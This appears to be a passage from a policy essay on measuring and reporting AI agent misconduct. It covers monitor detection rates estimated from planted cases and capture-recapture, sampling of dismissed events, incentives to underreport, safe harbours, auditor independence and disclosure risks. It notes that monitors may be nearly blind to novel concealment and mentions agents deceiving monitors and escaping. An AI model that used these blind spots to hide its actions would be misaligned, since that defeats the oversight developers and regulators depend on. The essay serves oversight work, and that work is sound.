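A developer can estimate how much its monitors miss by planting test cases, as airport security services do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Staff stage or write examples of misconduct and mix them into the records that the monitor reads. If the monitor flags 20 of 100 planted cases, its measured detection rate is 20%. Dividing the number of real events it finds by this rate gives an estimate of the total, so if it finds 10, there were probably about 50.

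That estimate is rough. With 20 of 100 planted cases found, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which would put the total between about 35 and 75. Chance also affects how many real events the monitor catches, which widens the range further. Even so, the correction can reverse the apparent trend. If the monitor finds 20 events the following year but its detection rate has risen to 50%, the estimated total has fallen from 50 to 40 even though the recorded count has doubled.

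The estimate will be too low if planted cases are easier to find than real ones. Suppose there were 45 clumsy events, which the monitor finds 20% of the time, and 100 well-hidden ones, which it finds 1% of the time. It would find about nine clumsy events and one hidden event. If staff had planted only clumsy cases, they would divide those ten events by 20% and estimate 50 events when there were 145.

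Planting both kinds of case would help, since dividing each count by its own detection rate gives the right answer, 45 plus 100. But the estimate would depend heavily on a single hidden event. There is a 37% chance that the monitor would find no hidden events, which would make the estimate about 45, while finding two would make it about 245. Staff can also plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of. The detection rate for misconduct that a model conceals in ways new to them may be close to zero, and no number of planted cases would reveal this.

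Developers can estimate the total number of events without artificial cases by comparing two separate ways of finding them. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. Suppose the monitor finds 10 events, people report 8, and 4 appear on both lists. The monitor found half of the events that people reported, so if it also found half of all events, there were 20. The estimate will be too low if both lists miss the same events, for example because a model hides its actions from everyone, so developers should treat it as a minimum.

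Federal guidance already recommends deliberately attacking monitors to test them, and placing "canaries", traps that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't. Developers could report the results as a detection rate for each kind of misconduct, next to the number of events.

### Volume, incentives and secrecy

Recording every near miss could overwhelm the people who read the records. Sidhu and colleagues warn that frequent alerts already burden staff heavily, and that developers may find it increasingly hard to balance that burden against the need for sensitive monitors. They also note that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for tracking near misses.

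Developers can store far more records than they investigate. They could examine every event with high potential severity, plus a random sample of the rest. Suppose staff classify 30,000 events as harmless, and independent reviewers read a random 300 of them and find three that could have done serious harm. The 30,000 then probably include about 300 such events, although the true number could plausibly be from about 60 to 870. Reading the sample measures how often staff underrate an event, and takes 1% of the effort of reading everything.

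Staff may underrate events on purpose. Hoefer points out that a candid report can be useful evidence for a regulator or for somebody suing the company. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over attacks by its agents, and much of what the public knows about those attacks came from investigations OpenAI had chosen to allow. The National Law Review article advises companies to have lawyers direct investigations where appropriate, to preserve legal protections for the findings. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

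GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends requiring companies to report near misses and testing "safe harbour" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Pilots' confidential reports to NASA are an imperfect precedent. A pilot who reports a misheard instruction is one of thousands, but a few companies cause most of the reportable AI incidents, so an experienced reader could often guess which one was involved. A safe harbour that protected a company from liability for harm to outsiders would also be hard to justify. Protecting reports of near misses seems much easier to defend, because there is no victim to compensate.

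Outside reviewers can check the classifications, but they may depend on the companies they check. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The November proposals suggest that the state could consider assigning auditors itself.

Detailed reports could also help attackers by describing unrepaired weaknesses. California already limits this risk. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records laws and has the state publish only an anonymised yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. That protects secrets, but the summary may come too late and be too vague to help another developer whose agents are about to find the same way out. Regulators could send technical details quickly to other developers and publish them after the repair.

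Later AI models may also learn from published reports. A transcript of an agent deceiving a monitor could end up in a future model's training data, along with an explanation of what gave the agent away. Højmark and colleagues showed that documents about what graders reward can change a model's behaviour, so documents about monitors plausibly could too. Developers can filter known transcripts out of their training data, but copies and discussions will spread across the internet. The most sensitive details are probably the planted cases and the exact signs that monitors look for, and outsiders can learn from an incident without them.
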